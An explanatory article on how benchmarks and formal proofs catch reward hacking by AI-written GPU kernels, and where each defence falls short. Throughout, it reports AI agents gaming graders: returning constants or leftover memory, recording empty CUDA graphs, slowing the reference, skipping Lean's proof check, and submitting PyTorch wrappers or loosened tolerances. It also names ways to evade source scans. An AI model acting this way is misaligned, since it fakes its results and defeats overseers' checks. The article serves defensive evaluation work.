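Metamorphic tests help most when the tolerance is larger than the expected output. In the KernelBench softmax over 393,216 numbers, a typical output is 0.0000025. Adding 20 to one input multiplies its exponential by about 485 million, which raises its output to more than 0.998. A kernel that returns zeros, or 1/n everywhere, is then wrong by nearly 1 at that output. Doubling both arrays also exposes a kernel that always returns 2 for the mean squared difference.

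A test of a token sampler has to check a relation between frequencies. The tester takes the most likely token and moves half of its probability to a token that had none. Each of the two should then come up half as often as the first token did before. If the original probability was 0.97, a correct sampler returns each about 485 times in 1,000 draws, with a standard deviation of about 16. A kernel that always picks the most likely token returns one of them 1,000 times and the other never, so it fails even when the original distribution was so peaked that the kernel passed a TVD test. A kernel that rotates through the tokens in the right proportions would still pass.

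### Requiring the same output twice

The simplest relation between runs is that the same input should give the same output. Wafer added this check after its 104.89x kernel returned garbage and passed. Its earlier defences ran each kernel several times to look for hidden streams, but they compared only the running times and discarded the outputs. The new check compares the outputs bit by bit. Wafer also clears PyTorch's memory cache between timed runs, so a kernel is less likely to read the same leftover numbers each time.

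For random samplers, this defence conflicts with the purpose of the kernel:

| Kernel | Repeat-run check | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Returns leftover memory that changes between runs | Rejects | Reject |
| Returns leftover memory that stays the same | Accepts | Reject |
| Returns a constant | Accepts | Reject |
| Correct sampler with no fixed seed | Rejects | Accept |
| Correct sampler with a fixed seed | Accepts | Accept |

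If the sampler takes a seed, the seed test for uniform generators resolves the conflict. A kernel that returns whatever is already in memory fails when the seed is repeated if the memory has changed between runs. If the memory hasn't changed, the kernel fails when the seed is new, as does a kernel that returns a constant.

If the sampler takes no seed, the grader can only require that repeated runs give different outputs. That rejects a program that returns a constant, but one that returns leftover memory may still pass, so a test of the distribution is needed to reject it.

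### Can the program reach the answer or the test?

Blocking one way to cheat can open another. Baronio and colleagues ran the new kernel before the reference so that it couldn't pick up the reference's answer from reused memory. But a kernel that runs first can fill the inputs with zeros before the reference reads them. The reference then multiplies zeros by zeros, and the two outputs match. A grader can prevent this by giving each program its own copy of the inputs.

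*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes a fix that doesn't depend on the order. The grader keeps the reference's output in memory until the comparison is over, so the new kernel's array can't occupy the same memory. This protects only the current answer, so a program that saved an earlier answer could still return it.

NVIDIA's grader copies the inputs before every timed run and shifts their memory addresses by 256 bytes, so a program can't use an address to look up a saved answer. It also runs each submission in its own process and checks that the timing functions haven't been replaced. When Lin and colleagues had AI agents optimise the benchmark's problems, these defences flagged 14.5% of submissions for reward hacking.

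One of those submissions used a CUDA graph, a recording of GPU operations that a program can replay. The program filled the output correctly while making the recording, but it ran the computation in a different stream from the one being recorded, so the recording was empty. The timed replays did nothing and finished almost instantly.

Isolation can also rule out legitimate programs. NVIDIA's grader forbids multiple streams, which legitimate programs use to run operations at the same time. The isolation is also incomplete, because the grader sends the reference outputs to the process that runs the new kernel and compares the results there. A program able to search that process's memory might find them.

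Running the grader in a separate process doesn't help if building the submission changes the test. *BenchShield* (2026) describes a theorem-proving task in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The agent submitted a file that turned on a debugging option to skip Lean's final proof check, then gave an invalid proof. The isolated grader rebuilt the project from that file and awarded full marks.

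Held-out inputs protect against programs that recognise the test. *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026) describes an agent that repairs faulty kernels using a small set of cases. A repair counts only if it passes a larger set covering the operation's full range of shapes, number formats and batch sizes. The larger set works best if the agent never receives its results, because even the minimal feedback in Gallego's proof can inflate a score. Drawing new sizes for each submission would make them harder to guess, but a kernel could still fail on a kind of input that the generator never produces.

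### Does the submitted kernel do the work?

A program that calls PyTorch gives the right answer on every input, hidden or not. KernelBench's optional static checker, which simonguozirui proposed in *Static Kernel Code Checker* (2025), looks for such programs by searching their source code for forbidden patterns without running it. It can flag PyTorch operators, try blocks that fall back to the reference, and classes that inherit everything from the reference. It also looks for evidence of real kernel code. The search takes little enough compute to scan large collections of existing kernels.

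The rules draw on Baronio and colleagues' work and on *Hacks and Defenses in Automatic GPU Kernel Generation*, a December 2025 post from DeepReinforce, the team behind CUDA-L1. simonguozirui warns that the list is incomplete and doesn't replace runtime checks. Users decide which patterns cause a failure and which cause only a warning, because KernelBench allows a program to leave some operations to PyTorch.

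A program can easily evade a search of its source code. If the checker forbids the text "torch.softmax", the program can join "soft" and "max" at runtime and look up the function by that name. One reviewer suggested replacing the forbidden functions with versions that raise an error, which would catch the call however the program wrote it. Lin and colleagues saw more extreme evasion in submissions that stored compiled machine code as a text string and loaded it at runtime, so the source contained no kernel to inspect.

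*CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Huawei's Ascend chips, gives credit for speed only if the grader detects the submitted kernel running on the chip. This check, like the launch check in *Dr. Kernel*, misses a kernel that only copies PyTorch's answer.

### Is the speed physically possible?

The comparison with a chip's peak speed that ruled out Wafer's result can be a routine check. In *KernelBench v0.1*, Scaling Intelligence Lab works out the limit for multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices in the 16-bit format BF16 on NVIDIA's H100:

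| | Work required | Chip's peak | Least possible time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 2 × 4096³ ≈ 137 billion operations | 990 trillion a second | 0.138 ms |
| Memory | 3 × 4096² × 2 bytes ≈ 100 MB | 3.35 TB a second | 0.03 ms |

The factor of 2 counts a multiplication and an addition for each step. The memory row assumes that the chip reads each input once and writes the output once. Since arithmetic and data movement can overlap, the larger of the two times is the minimum possible runtime. A reported time below 0.138 milliseconds therefore means something is wrong. Real kernels take longer than the minimum because they never use the chip perfectly, so the lab advises looking closely even at a kernel that comes very near it.

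The check misses programs that skip only part of the work. If a good kernel takes 0.20 milliseconds, one that skips a quarter of the multiplication might take 0.15, which is still a possible time for the full computation.

Checking a kernel's time against a calculated limit can also raise false alarms. The figure of 137 billion assumes the standard method of matrix multiplication, but one step of Strassen's algorithm needs only seven eighths of the multiplications. Lin and colleagues calculate limits automatically from the shapes of the arrays, so their tool can't allow for shortcuts that depend on the values. The kernel that multiplies by a diagonal matrix without doing the full multiplication could beat such a limit and still be correct. Lin and colleagues therefore treat an impossible time as a reason to inspect both the kernel and the limit.

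KernelBench's grader has a rougher check, which adds a warning if a kernel is more than 10 times as fast as the reference. A kernel that gets the warning can still pass, and a false ninefold speedup doesn't trigger it.

In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues report how several of these checks worked together in three live competitions for AMD kernels. Their system, KernelGuard, combines static rules, physical speed limits and an AI judge. When the judge is highly confident that it has found a new hack, the system turns the finding into a rule that takes little compute. Hacks made up 3.45% of submissions (4,889 of 141,800) before KernelGuard was introduced and 0.37% (152 of 40,998) afterwards. Both figures count only recognised hacks, and the drop may partly reflect other changes during the competitions, such as cheats leaving or hiding their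 work better.

### The hacker–fixer loop

All these defences depend on knowing how a test can be hacked. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to look for hacks. They gave three leading models 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks and told them to pass the tests without solving the tasks. The models found hacks for 323 tasks (16%) without seeing the tests' source code. This figure is the share of tasks that models could hack when told to, not how often they hack unprompted. None of the tasks came from KernelBench.

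The researchers then built a loop with three roles:

1. A hacker gets up to three attempts to pass the tests without solving the task. If all three fail, the loop stops.
2. A fixer changes the tests to block the successful hack.
3. A solver attempts the task legitimately. The loop keeps the change only if the solver passes.

The hacker can read the tests' source code for most of the process, which makes it more dangerous than the models that will later be tested. Fixers working on different tasks share their repairs. In one KernelBench task, a hacker exploited the speedup formula, which divides the reference's time by the new kernel's, by slowing the reference down. It found the reference in memory and made it do extra multiplications before each timed run, which produced a reported speedup of 93,862.

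The loop used a relatively weak model, Gemini 3 Flash, as both hacker and fixer. Zhong and colleagues tested the result against stronger models that couldn't see the tests. Some of these models received descriptions of known exploits, including 15 for KernelBench. Four of those 15 came at least partly from DeepReinforce's post.

| Share that passed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, known exploits (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 62% | 0% |
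| KernelBench, no hints (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench, no hints (Claude Opus 4.7) | 61% | 0% |
| KernelBench, legitimate kernels (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 98% | 98% |
| Terminal Bench, known exploits (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench, no hints (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal Bench, legitimate solutions (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 76% | 65% |

The 98% in the last KernelBench row reflects an extra repair to the grader. To save time, the researchers had used KernelBench's reference program as the solver instead of a language model. The reference never calls the standard PyTorch function for compiling custom kernels, so the loop did not detect the problem when a fixer blocked that function. The final grader stopped every attack but also rejected every legitimate kernel. The researchers then called the fixer once more with an example of a legitimate kernel that had failed,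 which solved the problem while still stopping the attacks.

The 0% results are limited in scope. They come from a single matrix-multiplication task, where a constant output would fail an ordinary comparison anyway. The surviving defences deal with processes, timers, disguised arrays and predictable seeds, and none tightens a tolerance or widens the range of inputs. An attack counted as successful only if it reported at least a 12-fold speedup, so a false 5-fold speedup would not appear in the table. The loop's hacker was also still finding new exploits when the run ended.

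On Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks, stricter tests rejected more legitimate work. In one task, the fixer added a check on the mathematics of a regression program, which blocked fake results but also valid solutions that used a different form of regression. Some tasks could not be fixed. One required the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but inside the test environment this leaves the same traces as an ordinary deletion.

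Zhong and colleagues estimate that they spent about $5,000 on model calls for all the hardening runs, comparisons and evaluations. The main KernelBench experiments also took about 48 hours on eight NVIDIA H200 chips. These costs are affordable for a benchmark that many developers share, especially since all the single-operation tasks in KernelBench use the same grader.

### Testing a port of Geant4 functions

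Scientific simulations allow further checks because their output must obey physical laws. In *Towards Certificate-Driven Software Porting*, Jha, Ghosh and Ganesh (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to translate two functions from Geant4, a program that simulates particles passing through matter, into GPU code. Both functions use random numbers. One calculates what happens when a photon scatters off an electron (Compton scattering), and the other assigns energy and motion to the fragments of an atomic nucleus.

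The grader runs the original and the translation on matching inputs, compares the results and, where the task requires it, checks that both use the same number of random numbers. It also checks that conservation laws hold and outputs stay within valid ranges, compares selected distributions from independent samples, and checks for memory errors. Tests withheld from the search use other workload sizes, new random sequences and inputs close to points where rounding could change a decision.

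A constructed example shows why conservation laws alone aren't enough. If a photon with energy E scatters at an angle θ off an electron at rest, energy and momentum conservation give its new energy as

E′ = E / (1 + (E / 511 keV)(1 − cos θ))

When the scattering angle θ is 0, the photon's energy doesn't change (E′ = E), so a program that copies every photon to the output unchanged obeys the conservation laws. So does a program that scatters every 511 keV photon by 90 degrees and halves its energy. A test of the distribution of angles rejects both programs. A test that counts the random numbers drawn also rejects both, unless they draw the numbers and ignore them.

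The accepted translations ran 13.78 and 23.54 times as fast as the original CPU code, including the time to convert and move data. The Compton function processed 14.9% more inputs per second on the GPU than a version written by experts. Jha and colleagues say acceptance means passing the required checks within their stated limits, and doesn't establish that a translation is equivalent to the original. They don't report planting faults in the translations, so we can't tell from the study how many wrong versions the grader would accept.

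Proofs supplemented the tests for a few requirements. One proof in Lean shows that the rules for dividing work among the GPU's threads ensure that each input is processed exactly once and stays matched to its own random sequence.

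## What a machine-checked proof establishes and what it leaves open

A machine-checked proof can cover every possible input, while a test checks only the inputs that somebody runs. Whether the proof rules out false accepts depends on the exact statement proved and on how well its mathematical model of the program and chip matches the real ones.

### From some inputs to all of them

In a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq or F*, people or AI models write mathematical statements and proofs, and a small program checks every step. Lean's users call this program the kernel, but it is unrelated to GPU kernels, so "checker" is the less confusing name.

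This Lean theorem concerns ReLU on whole numbers:

```lean
theorem relu_nonneg (x : Int) : 0 ≤ max x 0 :=
  Int.le_max_right x 0
```

The first line is the statement that for every integer x, the larger of x and 0 is at least 0. The second line is the proof, which applies a fact from Lean's library. The checker confirms that the proof is valid, which establishes the result for all integers without trying any values of x.

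Longer results have the same two parts. zkSecurity describes one about adding 256-bit numbers, where 20 lines of cryptic proof follow a readable specification. Only the checker needs those 20 lines, so a person who wants to know what the result means can skip them. This is why Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proofs a good task for language models. If a model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model tries again.

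A proof can be much longer than the statement it proves. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a complete Lean proof in 11 days, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. A mathematician can quickly confirm that this is the right statement without reading the 13 million lines.

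### The argument that proof ends reward hacking

For code, the argument goes like this:

1. The checker accepts only valid proofs.
2. The formal specification, a mathematical statement of what the program must do, captures what the user intended.
3. The model of the machine in the proof behaves like the real chip.
4. Therefore a program with an accepted proof does what the user intended, on every input.

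The conclusion follows from the three premises, so an objection has to dispute one of them. But even a perfect proof of correctness doesn't rule out some reward hacks. A program that calls PyTorch's own operator is equal to the reference by definition. A program that moves its work to another stream gives the right output, and only its measured time is wrong. A kernel that writes 1/n for mean(softmax(x)) would also be provably correct, because 1/n is the right answer.

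### Ways to fool a proof checker

Kleppmann calls it "virtually impossible to sneak an invalid proof past" the checker, because the checker is a small program that has itself been verified. Bypassing the checker is easier than getting it to accept an invalid proof. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny builds seven tiny Lean files that all compile. One contains a genuine proof, five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one classifies 1 as a prime number. The files are demonstrations and do not come from incidents involving AI.

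| How the file misleads | Files | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a definition or type, so the statement has a different meaning | 3 | Reading the statement and its definitions |
| Adds an axiom or leaves a placeholder | 2 | Listing the axioms |
| Skips the checker | 1 | Replaying the proof in a checker |

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Most mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms, but an author can add others, even false ones such as "2 + 2 = 5". An author can also write "sorry" in place of a proof, and Lean records this as an extra axiom. The command "#print axioms" lists every axiom that a theorem depends on. Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026), in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, run this check on every proof and helper lemma that their AI agents write, and accept only the three standard axioms.

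The theorem-proving agent in *BenchShield* skipped the checker. A grader can guard against this by replaying the finished proof in a separate checker that ignores the submission's settings. The Lean project (2026) hosts independent checkers written in C++, Rust and Lean itself. If two of them give different results for the same proof, at least one has a bug.

A kernel verifier's result often depends on more than a small proof checker being correct. Many verifiers use an SMT solver, a program that decides logical formulas automatically, and Browne and colleagues accept the solver's answers without having Lean recheck them. Martínez and Sorensen (2026), in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, acknowledge that bugs in solvers and proof checkers have let false results through. They argue that all verified kernels share the same tools, which specialists keep examining, while every new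 benchmark has its own untested tolerances and reference code. That seems right, and it is a reason to trust the tools more than a new benchmark, though not completely.

None of the automatic checks catches the problem in the first row of the table. The three files with this problem passed Lean's checker and a second one written in Rust because their proofs are valid, but they prove something other than what a reader would assume.

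### Theorems that are weaker than they look

A misleading theorem statement can also be an honest mistake. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. The theorem a − b ≥ 0 is therefore true for any a and b, even though it looks like a guarantee that b never exceeds a.

A vacuous specification has conditions that no input can meet. Suppose a theorem states that a kernel returns the softmax of every row with more than 4,096 numbers and fewer than 1,024. No such row exists, so the theorem holds for every kernel, including one that returns zeros. *LARK* guards against this with a proof that, for every permitted input, some starting state satisfies the conditions.

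Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes using Claude Opus to verify the mathematics behind the company's VEIL system. A mistake in the trusted base, the part that people have to take on trust, made one theorem weaker than the claim in the company's paper. Claude had proved the stronger version internally, although the weaker one would have been easier. Succinct never caught the model taking shortcuts or adding axioms. But it found most of the problems only after building a tool to audit the statements, so an accepted proof alone would not have revealed them.

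Developers can use negative controls for specifications too, by checking whether a deliberately bad program satisfies the specification before asking for a proof. Martínez and Sorensen also suggest writing several specifications independently and comparing them.

### A sampler specification that a constant satisfies

For a token sampler, it is easy to write a specification that sounds reasonable and doesn't require any sampling. In this constructed example, f(p, u) is the token that a kernel returns, given probabilities p₁ to p_V and a string u of k random bits. The first attempt requires every returned token to have a positive probability:

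if f(p, u) = i, then p_i > 0, for every p and u

A kernel that ignores the random number u and always returns the most likely token satisfies the property that the returned token has positive probability. The V token probabilities add up to 1, so the largest is at least 1/V, which is positive. That is a complete proof, and a sound checker should accept it. The property is still useful because it rules out tokens that a top-k or top-p filter has removed.

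A stronger specification counts how many of the 2^k possible strings lead to each token:

| #{u : f(p, u) = i} / 2^k − p_i | ≤ δ, for every p and i

The symbol # means "the number of", and δ is a small allowance for rounding. The constant kernel returns its chosen token j for every string, so j's share is 1 and the error is 1 − p_j. With four equally likely tokens, the error is 0.75. The specification covers every p, so this one case rules out a proof that the constant kernel meets it. A statistical test might never include a flat distribution, and it must also allow for sampling noise, which the exact count doesn't have.

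The allowance is necessary because 2^k strings can't be divided in every proportion. With k = 3 there are eight strings, and probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 would need 5.6, 1.6 and 0.8 of them. An inverse-CDF sampler that reads u as a number from 0 to 7 and divides it by 8 returns the first token for six strings, the second for two and the third for none. Every share is within 1/8 of the right one, so with δ = 1/8 the specification would accept a sampler that never returns a token whose probability should be 10%, just as a test with a loose tolerance could. With 32 bits, δ can be about 0.0000000002, plus something for rounding in the sums.

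Two rows in a batch can each meet this specification while sharing one random number, u. A joint specification rules this out by requiring that the share of random inputs that give token i in the first row and token j in the second equal p_i · q_j, where q is the second row's probabilities. For example, if both rows have the same four equally likely tokens and share u, they always select the same token, so the pair (1, 2) has a share of 0 instead of 1/16.

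All these statements are about numbers of strings. To conclude that users will see token i with probability p_i, one has to assume that u is uniformly random. In practice u comes from a generator such as Philox, whose output depends entirely on the key and counter. Each round of Philox is provably reversible because the constants M0 and M1 are odd, so with a fixed key, the 2¹²⁸ possible counters give every possible output exactly once. But a generator that returned the counter itself would have the same property, and its outputs would just go up in order. Nobody has proved that Philox's output has no usable pattern. The evidence is that it passes statistical tests and that nobody has found such a pattern.

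### One hundred verified kernels

Martínez and Sorensen produced a verified kernel for each of the 100 single-operation tasks in KernelBench Level 1. None of these kernels is a sampler, so the work didn't involve the hardest part of the sampler example.

Kuiper is a GPU programming language built on F*. Each kernel has a specification, and the verifier checks the code against it before Kuiper translates the code into CUDA, the usual language for NVIDIA chips. In a simple matrix multiplication, each thread can read both inputs but can write to only one cell of the output. No two threads share a cell, so they can't overwrite each other's results. The proof for one thread relies on a loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. Here, the invariant is that after l passes, the running total equals the sum of the first l products, so at the end of the loop the total includes every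 product. A further step combines the results for individual cells into a theorem about the whole matrix.

AI agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 wrote almost all of the code, and a person planned and reviewed the work. An agent first wrote a kernel that passed KernelBench's tests, and at this stage it could skip proofs with the command admit(). It then had to remove every admit() and write the specification and the missing proofs, using the verifier's error messages to find the steps that failed. Much of the effort went into reusable parts. After an agent had verified the mean squared error, three other loss functions took about 60 lines each.

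The agents tried to pass without doing the work here too. Early on they repeatedly submitted Python wrappers that called the PyTorch reference, CUDA code that bypassed the verified kernel, and test scripts with tolerances they had adjusted. Martínez and Sorensen banned these in writing and made every solution run KernelBench's own test function. A proof covers only the code it is about, so a grader still has to check that the submitted program runs that code.

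Some proofs are also incomplete. The researchers left a few technical lemmas about memory access unproved because proving them by hand would be tedious. The kernels also aren't yet competitive in speed, which is what most people want from AI-written kernels.

### Proofs that ignore rounding

For simple operations such as ReLU, Martínez and Sorensen's specifications define the exact output. The paper's text counts 14 tasks with exact specifications, but its appendix marks 22. The other specifications require the output to approximate the correct real number but set no limit on rounding error.

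In the researchers' own example, a textbook kernel for multiplying a matrix by a vector differed from PyTorch by as much as 53.5 and failed KernelBench's test. When they changed only the way it adds numbers, to Kahan summation, the difference fell to about 0.03. About a million products of random numbers between 0 and 1 add up to roughly 262,000, so the larger error is only about 0.02%, though the researchers describe the outputs as being of order one. Some users would accept that error and others wouldn't, but both versions satisfy the same specification, so the proof doesn't show which one they have.

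A proof over real numbers can miss serious rounding errors. It would accept the variance formula in the GPT-5.5 kernel that Zhang and colleagues caught, because the formula is correct in exact arithmetic. Multiplying the test inputs by 3 exposed the bug.

*LARK* also proves its theorems in exact arithmetic, and its researchers leave rounding and overflow to tests on a real GPU. Browne and colleagues instead reason about 32-bit floating-point numbers directly. The difference matters for two formulas that are equal over the real numbers:

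e^x / (1 + e^x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

For x = 100, e^x is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number and becomes infinity. The left side is then infinity divided by infinity, which is NaN, while the right side is 1. A proof over real numbers would still allow a kernel to replace one side with the other.

Browne and colleagues use fixed programs rather than a language model to translate both the PyTorch reference and the CUDA kernel into Lean, so an agent can't mistranslate its own code in its favour. They treat functions such as e^x as unknown symbols, so the proof holds whatever those functions return, as long as the reference and the kernel use the same implementation. That assumption can fail if the reference runs on a CPU and the kernel on a GPU.

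In the experiment, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5 each attempted 30 KernelBench problems, with up to five rounds per problem. The run took about 14 hours for GPT-5.6 Terra and 9 hours for Claude Opus 5, on a single workstation without a GPU. The researchers report finding errors in kernels that had passed ordinary tests and would also have passed proofs over real numbers or integers.

Sutter (2026) reports in *A Team of Researchers from Columbia and CertiK Introduce TensorLean* that TensorLean, a verifier from Columbia University and the security company CertiK, proves that a kernel's algebra is exactly right, then separately bounds the rounding error.

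| Project | Arithmetic in the proof | Limit on rounding error |
|---|---|---|
| Martínez and Sorensen | Exact floating-point for simple operations, idealised real numbers for the rest | None for the idealised part |
| *LARK* | Exact real numbers | None, left to tests |
| Browne and colleagues | 32-bit floating-point | Not needed where both sides match exactly |
| TensorLean | Exact algebra plus a separate error bound | Yes, a stated tolerance |

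### Errors in timing that tests can't see

Proofs have a clearer advantage with data races. A race occurs when two threads use the same memory without a fixed order and at least one of them writes to it. The output may be right on every test run because the threads happen to finish in a harmless order.

*LARK* gives an example from matrix multiplication. Threads load blocks of the inputs into shared memory, multiply them, then load the next blocks. A barrier, which makes the threads wait for one another, must come before each new load. Without it, one thread can overwrite a number that another is still reading. A kernel without the barrier differs from a correct one by one line in about 300, and it can pass every test on a given chip. But the proof fails, and the failure identifies two threads that access the same memory cell.

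The researchers also tried ten kernels adapted from widely used language-model software. Nine passed. The tenth, a softmax from the llm.c project, reads a neighbouring output cell while another thread may be writing to it. The kernel discards the value it reads, so its output is right either way and comparing outputs could not reveal the race. The researchers call this race benign but reject the kernel because their method has no theorem for any kernel with a race. Nine of the ten adapted kernels also differ in meaning from the originals, for example by treating a 64-bit index as a 32-bit one, so the theorems apply to the adapted versions.

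Sutter reports that TensorLean found a race in FlashAttention-4 that had not appeared in 17,760 test runs. Even that many runs can miss a rare fault. If the runs were independent, a fault that occurs in 0.017% of runs, or about 170 per million, would have had a 5% chance of never appearing in them.

For each kernel, TensorLean tries to prove four properties: it has no races, it always finishes, its output is within the tolerance, and it leaves other memory unchanged. A developer writes the specification, and TensorLean builds a graph of which operations must happen before others. If the graph rules out races, TensorLean can analyze the threads as if they ran one after another. The researchers checked 149 kernel instances, meaning kernels in particular configurations, and proved 83 correct. The other 66 led them to 38 bugs in six projects, 23 of them in FlashAttention. The specifications are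 much shorter to review than the kernel source, at 10,278 lines compared with 151,285, but they are still long enough to contain mistakes.

A proof that a kernel is safe is much weaker than a proof that it computes the right result. *Provably Safe and Fast GPU Kernels in Rust* (Pasham, 2026) describes a tool that proves a kernel has no races, stays within its memory and uses barriers properly. Pasham points out that safe code can subtract where it should add. A kernel that fills its output with zeros could also be safe.

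### The model and the real machine

*LARK*'s main theorem has roughly this form:

for every input x and every memory state that holds x, the kernel finishes without a fault and its output equals the reference's

Because the theorem covers every such memory state, a kernel that returns whatever was already in memory can't satisfy it. Leftover numbers that happen to be correct in one state will be wrong in another. The theorem therefore rules out one of the oldest KernelBench hacks, even if nobody anticipated it.

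The theorem uses a mathematical model of memory, though, and in *LARK* that memory is unlimited. Wafer's 104.89x kernel went wrong because it requested 256 bytes more shared memory than the chip had. A proof based on *LARK*'s model can't reveal that fault, because the model leaves out the hardware limit that the kernel exceeded.

The researchers check their definition of each GPU operation against a real chip, using random operands. The argument's third premise therefore rests partly on testing, but these tests cover a fixed list of operations and don't have to be repeated for each kernel.

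Other models include more of the hardware. *LARK* does not accept kernels with asynchronous operations, which let a chip move data while it computes. *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (Koska, Koska and Koska, 2026) models these operations and uses the model to prove that simple versions of matrix multiplication, FlashAttention and a three-kernel pipeline are correct. PTX is the low-level code that CUDA programs are compiled into before they are translated into the chip's own instructions.

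A proof about source code also depends on the compiler being correct. Two of the bugs TensorLean found were miscompilations, which a proof about the source would miss because the source was right. TorchLean's *GPU and CUDA Boundaries*, the manual for a Lean library of neural-network operations, warns that Lean "does not look inside" a compiled kernel. A proof about the compiled program removes the dependence on the compiler. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes such a proof for a complete program on an ordinary x86 processor. TensorLean and *LARK* can work on PTX, which is closer to the chip than CUDA, but their results still depend on the correct translation of PTX into machine code.

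The formal model can also fail to match the program. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 write a Lean version of the Claude Agent SDK, a software toolkit, which led to 16 proposed fixes. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, accept that the bugs are real but object that such a run doesn't establish that the code is correct. The proofs are about the Lean version, and somebody has to check that it matches the original.

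### Proofs for 123 libraries

The largest recent project concerns ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs and checking for crashes. Each test has an entry point, a small program that passes an input to the library.

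The researchers turned these tests into theorems. As EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains, each theorem states that one compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmers wrote into the code). There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, too many to test. Claude wrote the proofs, Rocq checked them, and the work took a few weeks.

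The guarantee covers 239 entry points and excludes any library functions they don't call. The programs are single-threaded and compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor that most computers don't use. The theorems also assume a particular model of Linux and a fixed amount of memory. They don't rule out other bugs in the libraries.

The theorems also don't require the libraries to do their jobs. An image decoder that ignored its input and returned a blank picture would never crash, so it could satisfy the theorem. There is no sign that this happened, and programmers wrote most of the code long before anyone asked for a proof. But Claude patched some libraries, and a proof that the patched version doesn't crash can't show that the patch kept every feature, though ordinary tests can help check this. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for targets that needed no changes, the specifications for targets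 it couldn't prove, and trusted components it had not released before. It has invited outsiders to check them.

The proofs in this project are too long for anyone to review by reading them. Their reported lengths are 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*) and a billion lines (Keles, 2026, *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*). Reviewers have to concentrate on the 239 statements and the model of the machine.

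### Whether testing can ever be enough

Martínez and Sorensen argue that testing, however sophisticated, is "fundamentally inadequate" to prevent buggy kernels and reward hacking. Kernels have too many combinations of shapes, formats and settings to test them all, and a model can exploit any difference between the test and the real specification.

Their evidence includes KernelBench's test of a softmax over 393,216 numbers. Besides the all-zero kernel, the test accepted one with a missing barrier, one that skipped half the outputs, and one that stored every value one place too far right. These are failures of one weak test, and better inputs would expose at least the last two. Their more general argument uses a kernel deliberately built to compute softmax correctly unless two of its inputs match a secret 64-bit pattern. A random test would hit that pattern about once in 18 quintillion tries,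 while an attempt to prove the kernel correct for all inputs would fail immediately.

Shah and Shrestha are more optimistic about testing. They conclude that contracts with no tolerance, such as requiring NaN wherever the reference returns it, "would close most of the gap" between reported and real correctness. But "most" is their judgement, because they didn't measure how many faults their twelve checks missed.

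The two positions are compatible, because better tests may well catch most faults in kernels that nobody designed to get past them and still fail against a program built to do so. No study described here found an AI model planting a secret trigger. The closest case is GPT-5.5's ReLU, which has a shortcut for the benchmark's exact shape. But Martínez and Sorensen's argument becomes more relevant the more a model trains against a particular set of tests.

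Their claim is too strong if it covers all possible kernels. A function of a single 16-bit number has only 65,536 possible inputs, and a grader can try every one. If the kernel handles each number separately and has no races or hidden state, testing every input amounts to a proof. This is impossible in practice for the long softmax, whose input takes up more than 12 million bits.

Martínez and Sorensen also criticise tests for rejecting good kernels. Five matrix multiplications written in Triton failed KernelBench's tolerance of 0.0001 only because Triton uses the shortened TF32 format by default, and all five passed at 0.001. But verifiers reject good kernels too. *LARK* rejected the softmax with the benign race, and it rejects any kernel with atomic operations, which let threads update a shared number safely.

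Proofs also take a lot of computation. On *LARK*'s five harder tasks, which fuse several operations, Opus 5.5 verified every kernel but used an average of 107 million input tokens on each. At that rate, verifying the roughly 20,000 kernels in Baronio and colleagues' training run would take about 2 trillion input tokens. For now, then, a developer would have to rely on tests during training and save proofs for the most important kernels.
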